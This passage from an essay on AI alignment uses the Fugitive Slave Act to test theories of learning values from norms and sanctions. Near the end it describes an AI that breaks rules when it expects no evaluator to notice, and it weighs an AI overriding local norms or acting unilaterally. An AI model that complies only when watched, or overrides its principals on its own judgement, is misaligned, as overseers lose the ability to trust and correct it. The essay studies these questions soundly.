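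In her talk, Hadfield acknowledged that some communities have terrible values, but said, "that's the human problem". She considers it undemocratic for researchers to pick good values and put them into machines. This is a strong argument against letting a company privately choose values for a billion users, but it is weaker for the United States of 1850, where the people the law harmed most could not vote or sit on a jury. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell say that a democratic order reflects the equal worth and dignity of everyone, which gives them a reason to reject the Act. But that reason comes from their idea of democracy, and a learner could not have found it in the norms that federal courts enforced.

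### Appropriate conduct without shared values

Leibo and colleagues want AI systems to behave appropriately for each community and role, so that a comedy-writing tool may swear but a kindergarten teacher's assistant may not. They do not assume that people share deep values for an AI to discover. They think societies hold together despite fundamental disagreements because norms, courts and legislatures keep conflicts under control, and that a search for common values may end with one group imposing its own on the rest. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) compares society to a patchwork of communities and argues that when communities cannot agree, they should aim to manage conflict and coexist.

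An AI that followed this advice might have thought it appropriate to return John Price to slavery when it was in Kentucky and to free him when it was in Oberlin. The quilt paper acknowledges that communities often apply their norms to outsiders, as when a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. The Fugitive Slave Act went much further, because it compelled people in one community to help another capture people who had escaped slavery.

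The Act was also a way of managing conflict, meant to keep the peace between slave states and free states at the expense of people who had no say in the bargain. A compromise can last for years because its victims are too weak to threaten it, so stability is poor evidence that an arrangement is acceptable.

Leibo and colleagues concede that appropriate conduct is not always good conduct, citing slavery, which people once considered appropriate. They could reply that they aim for collective flourishing, which requires keeping the losers of a decision engaged in society as well as satisfying a powerful group of winners. The Act failed by that standard. But its supporters did not regard enslaved people as members of society whose engagement mattered, and it is difficult to explain why those supporters were wrong using a theory that starts from a community's own standards.

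### Rules that were never meant to express values

*Just Make a New Rule!*, an online essay about human societies, argues that values belong to individuals, who express them in how they live, and that rules only keep one person's freedom from interfering with another's. For example, manufacturers stopped putting lead in paint when the United States banned it in 1978, and those still using mercury stopped when it was banned in 1991. They had only wanted to make paint, so the rules worked without anyone having to write down everything society cares about.

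If this is right, a record of sanctions is a list of settled disputes, and we should not expect a value learner to find values in it. That would explain why someone in Ohio might obey the Fugitive Slave Act while hating slavery. But the claim is too strong in general, since Sznycer and Patrick found that modern people's rankings of the offences in ancient codes largely match the severity of the codes' penalties.

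Commenters on the essay object that simple rules need judgement. If a moderator bans "moron", members will switch to "idiot" and then "numbskull", and a ban on calling people children will also apply to someone who posts a photograph of their own children. The essay answers that people can keep improving their rules, because few people are determined to defeat a rule's purpose.

The Act fails the essay's test of whether a rule helps people live in "freedom and dignity". Congress eventually repealed the Act, but by then commissioners had sent many people into slavery. An AI would have needed to know this test to recognise the Act as a bad rule before its repeal, and a list of rules and penalties does not include it.

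### Standards that nobody could reasonably reject

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that an AI should follow norms that suit its role and that the people it affects could agree on. For example, a self-driving car should obey the rules of the road. A general assistant should respect its user's values, leave hard choices to the user and refuse to harm other people directly. Where real negotiation is impractical, developers can ask what the parties would agree to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a demanding version of this idea, in which developers must be able to justify an AI's standards to everyone affected, on grounds that none of them could reasonably reject.

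This makes an enforced norm a proposal that still needs justification. Private support is not enough to justify it either, because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, oppressive norms can shape the preferences of the people who live under them. If a slave-catcher had asked an AI assistant to trace John Price, the assistant should have refused, since Price could reasonably reject any standard that allowed it to help. The requirement of agreement is essential because an AI clerk that followed only the ordinary ideal of a good clerk would have processed the commissioner's papers quickly and accurately.

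The parties may never agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people who disagree can each run their own AI when it has little effect on outsiders, and that they have a reason to negotiate at least minimal safety standards when it could do serious harm. Agreeing on a few norms should also be easier than agreeing on how to rank every possible outcome.

Those replies are convincing for an assistant's tone or privacy settings, but they would not have helped much in 1850. Slaveholders profited from the lack of agreement, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that disagreement can allow some people to exploit others. Supporters of the theory can still condemn the Act by denying that a slaveholder could reasonably object to abolition, since such an objection doesn't count the enslaved person as a party to the agreement. But someone has to make that judgement before the imagined negotiation begins.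 As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write of collectively endorsed standards, "we had better make sure that a 'we' exists to endorse them".

### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man called Fred who asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Someone who wants to help Fred should consider what he would choose if he knew that. Yudkowsky applies this to all of humanity. He proposes that a superintelligent AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had spent longer growing up together, and should act on those wishes where they strongly agree.

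Yudkowsky gives slavery as a reason for an AI not to simply adopt present norms. Slavery once seemed normal, and people may later be just as horrified by something that seems normal now. A record of what a society rewards, blames and punishes would help an AI understand the people whose wishes it was extrapolating, but it would not be enough to determine those wishes.

Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so agreement in this theory is not a majority vote. That matters for the Fugitive Slave Act because enslaved people, who made up 14% of the population in the 1850 census (about 3.2 million of 23.2 million), could have lost a vote in which everyone took part.

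Leibo and colleagues object that the proposal attributes moral disagreement to misunderstanding, too little thought or impulses that people would disown. Some defenders of slavery knew it intimately and wrote long books in its favour. They might have changed their minds with more knowledge and reflection, but nobody can test this.

Checking the AI's conclusions would be difficult. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Many would be appalled that federal law had ended slavery, and interracial marriage would disgust even most abolitionists. They might have vetoed that future if they could. He is therefore unsure whether a "Last Judge" should inspect the predicted outcome before the AI acts on it.

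Yudkowsky says that where people's extrapolated wishes remain too uncertain or confused, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess. This answers part of the objection, because the proposal does not require everyone to agree on everything. But an AI that waited for agreement in 1850 might have left the Act in force. Yudkowsky presented the proposal as unfinished and wrote that he might scrap it the following year.

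### Whose sanctions should count

All these views need some way of weighing one person's objections against another's. Economists often do this with a weighted sum. John Harsanyi proved that if an AI and all the people it serves satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice and hold the same beliefs, and the AI prefers whatever everyone prefers, then the AI's objective must have the form

*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*U*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*x*).

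*U*ᵢ(*x*) is how good outcome *x* is for person *i*, and *w*ᵢ is that person's weight. Harsanyi needed a separate argument to show that the weights should be equal.

An AI that learns its values from records of punishment gives more weight to people with more power to punish, because they have more influence on those records, even though no one chose this weighting. Under the Fugitive Slave Act, the record included a commissioner's decision but not the testimony of the person he sent into slavery. Adding more federal cases would have repeated the omission.

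Giving everyone's judgements equal weight would be an improvement, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this is not always enough. If most of the people who label data for an AI do not notice a form of discrimination, the average of their judgements will not reflect it. Developers could instead recruit labellers from the groups that a harm affects most, or, where people disagree sharply, give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. One reason to do this is fairness, and another is that people who suffer a harm tend to know more about it.

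If people who had escaped slavery had held such a veto, the Act could not have survived. Slaveholders would have said that they were affected too, since the law protected what they regarded as their property. The learner would therefore also need to judge how serious each complaint was. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that anyone can compare all human interests on one scale, but they think some comparisons are clear. For instance, one person's wish to avoid severe illness should outweigh another's wish to avoid the inconvenience of a mask. A person's liberty outweighs a slaveholder's income at least as clearly.

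A value learner should record who imposed each sanction and who had no means of imposing any. It could then look for the second group's objections elsewhere, such as in the memoirs of people who had escaped.

### Norms as limits and norms as goals

An AI can use a norm to restrict its own actions or as something to bring about in the world. If *V*(*a*) is how well action *a* serves the AI's task, and *N*(*a*) is the number of breaches that anyone will commit if the AI takes that action, then the AI can

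treat the norm as a limit: maximise *V*(*a*) among actions that do not break the norm

treat the norm as a goal: minimise *N*(*a*).

On the forum for home cooks, an AI that treats the rule against insults as a limit will not insult anyone, while one that treats it as a goal might ban every member who seems irritable, or close the forum. An AI that treated the Fugitive Slave Act as a limit would have refused to hide John Price, while one that treated it as a goal would have searched farmhouses for people like him. Both would have done wrong, but the second would have done far more harm, so a learner that is unsure about a norm has good reason to treat it only as a limit.

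Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise want norms to act as constraints within which an AI can serve different people's aims. The AI then has to learn a fairly small set of rules rather than everyone's preferences. But some norms require action. If a marshal ordered a bystander to help capture a fugitive, the bystander could not obey the Act by doing nothing.

How developers build the limit also matters. *Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that scoring an AI's behaviour tends to make its compliance depend on whether it thinks someone is evaluating it. Suppose an AI gains 5 points by breaking a rule and loses 20 if an evaluator notices. It obeys if it expects an evaluator to notice half the time, because the expected loss is 10 points, but breaks the rule if it expects an evaluator to notice only 10% of the time, because the expected loss is then 2 points. The penalty works like one of Cooter's prices.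 The paper recommends designing systems so that the most serious prohibited actions are unavailable, and leaving less clear-cut norms to the AI's dispositions and to human oversight.

If an AI is built to be incapable of breaking a norm, a mistake about that norm becomes harder to undo. If AI had existed in 1850, a government could have required developers to build systems that were incapable of helping people escape slavery. Developers therefore need a stronger reason for building in such a limit than the fact that a society punishes the act.

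An AI that departs from local norms also needs a justification, because it is acting on the judgement of its developer, an imagined agreement or its own reasoning. Yudkowsky suggests that preventing something should require less agreement than making something happen. Later in the same essay, he makes this rule optional, because requiring too much compromise could make the programmers' early mistakes hard to correct.

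The asymmetry is still useful for an AI with much less power than he had in mind. If an AI clerk openly declined to prepare a commissioner's papers, people could still argue with it, replace it or do the work themselves, whereas an AI that broke into the hotel to free John Price would make the decision for them. Most people today would admire the rescue, and an AI that could only refuse would have left Price in the hotel, but an AI with the same confidence as the rescuer and worse judgement might have joined the crowd in Little Rock.
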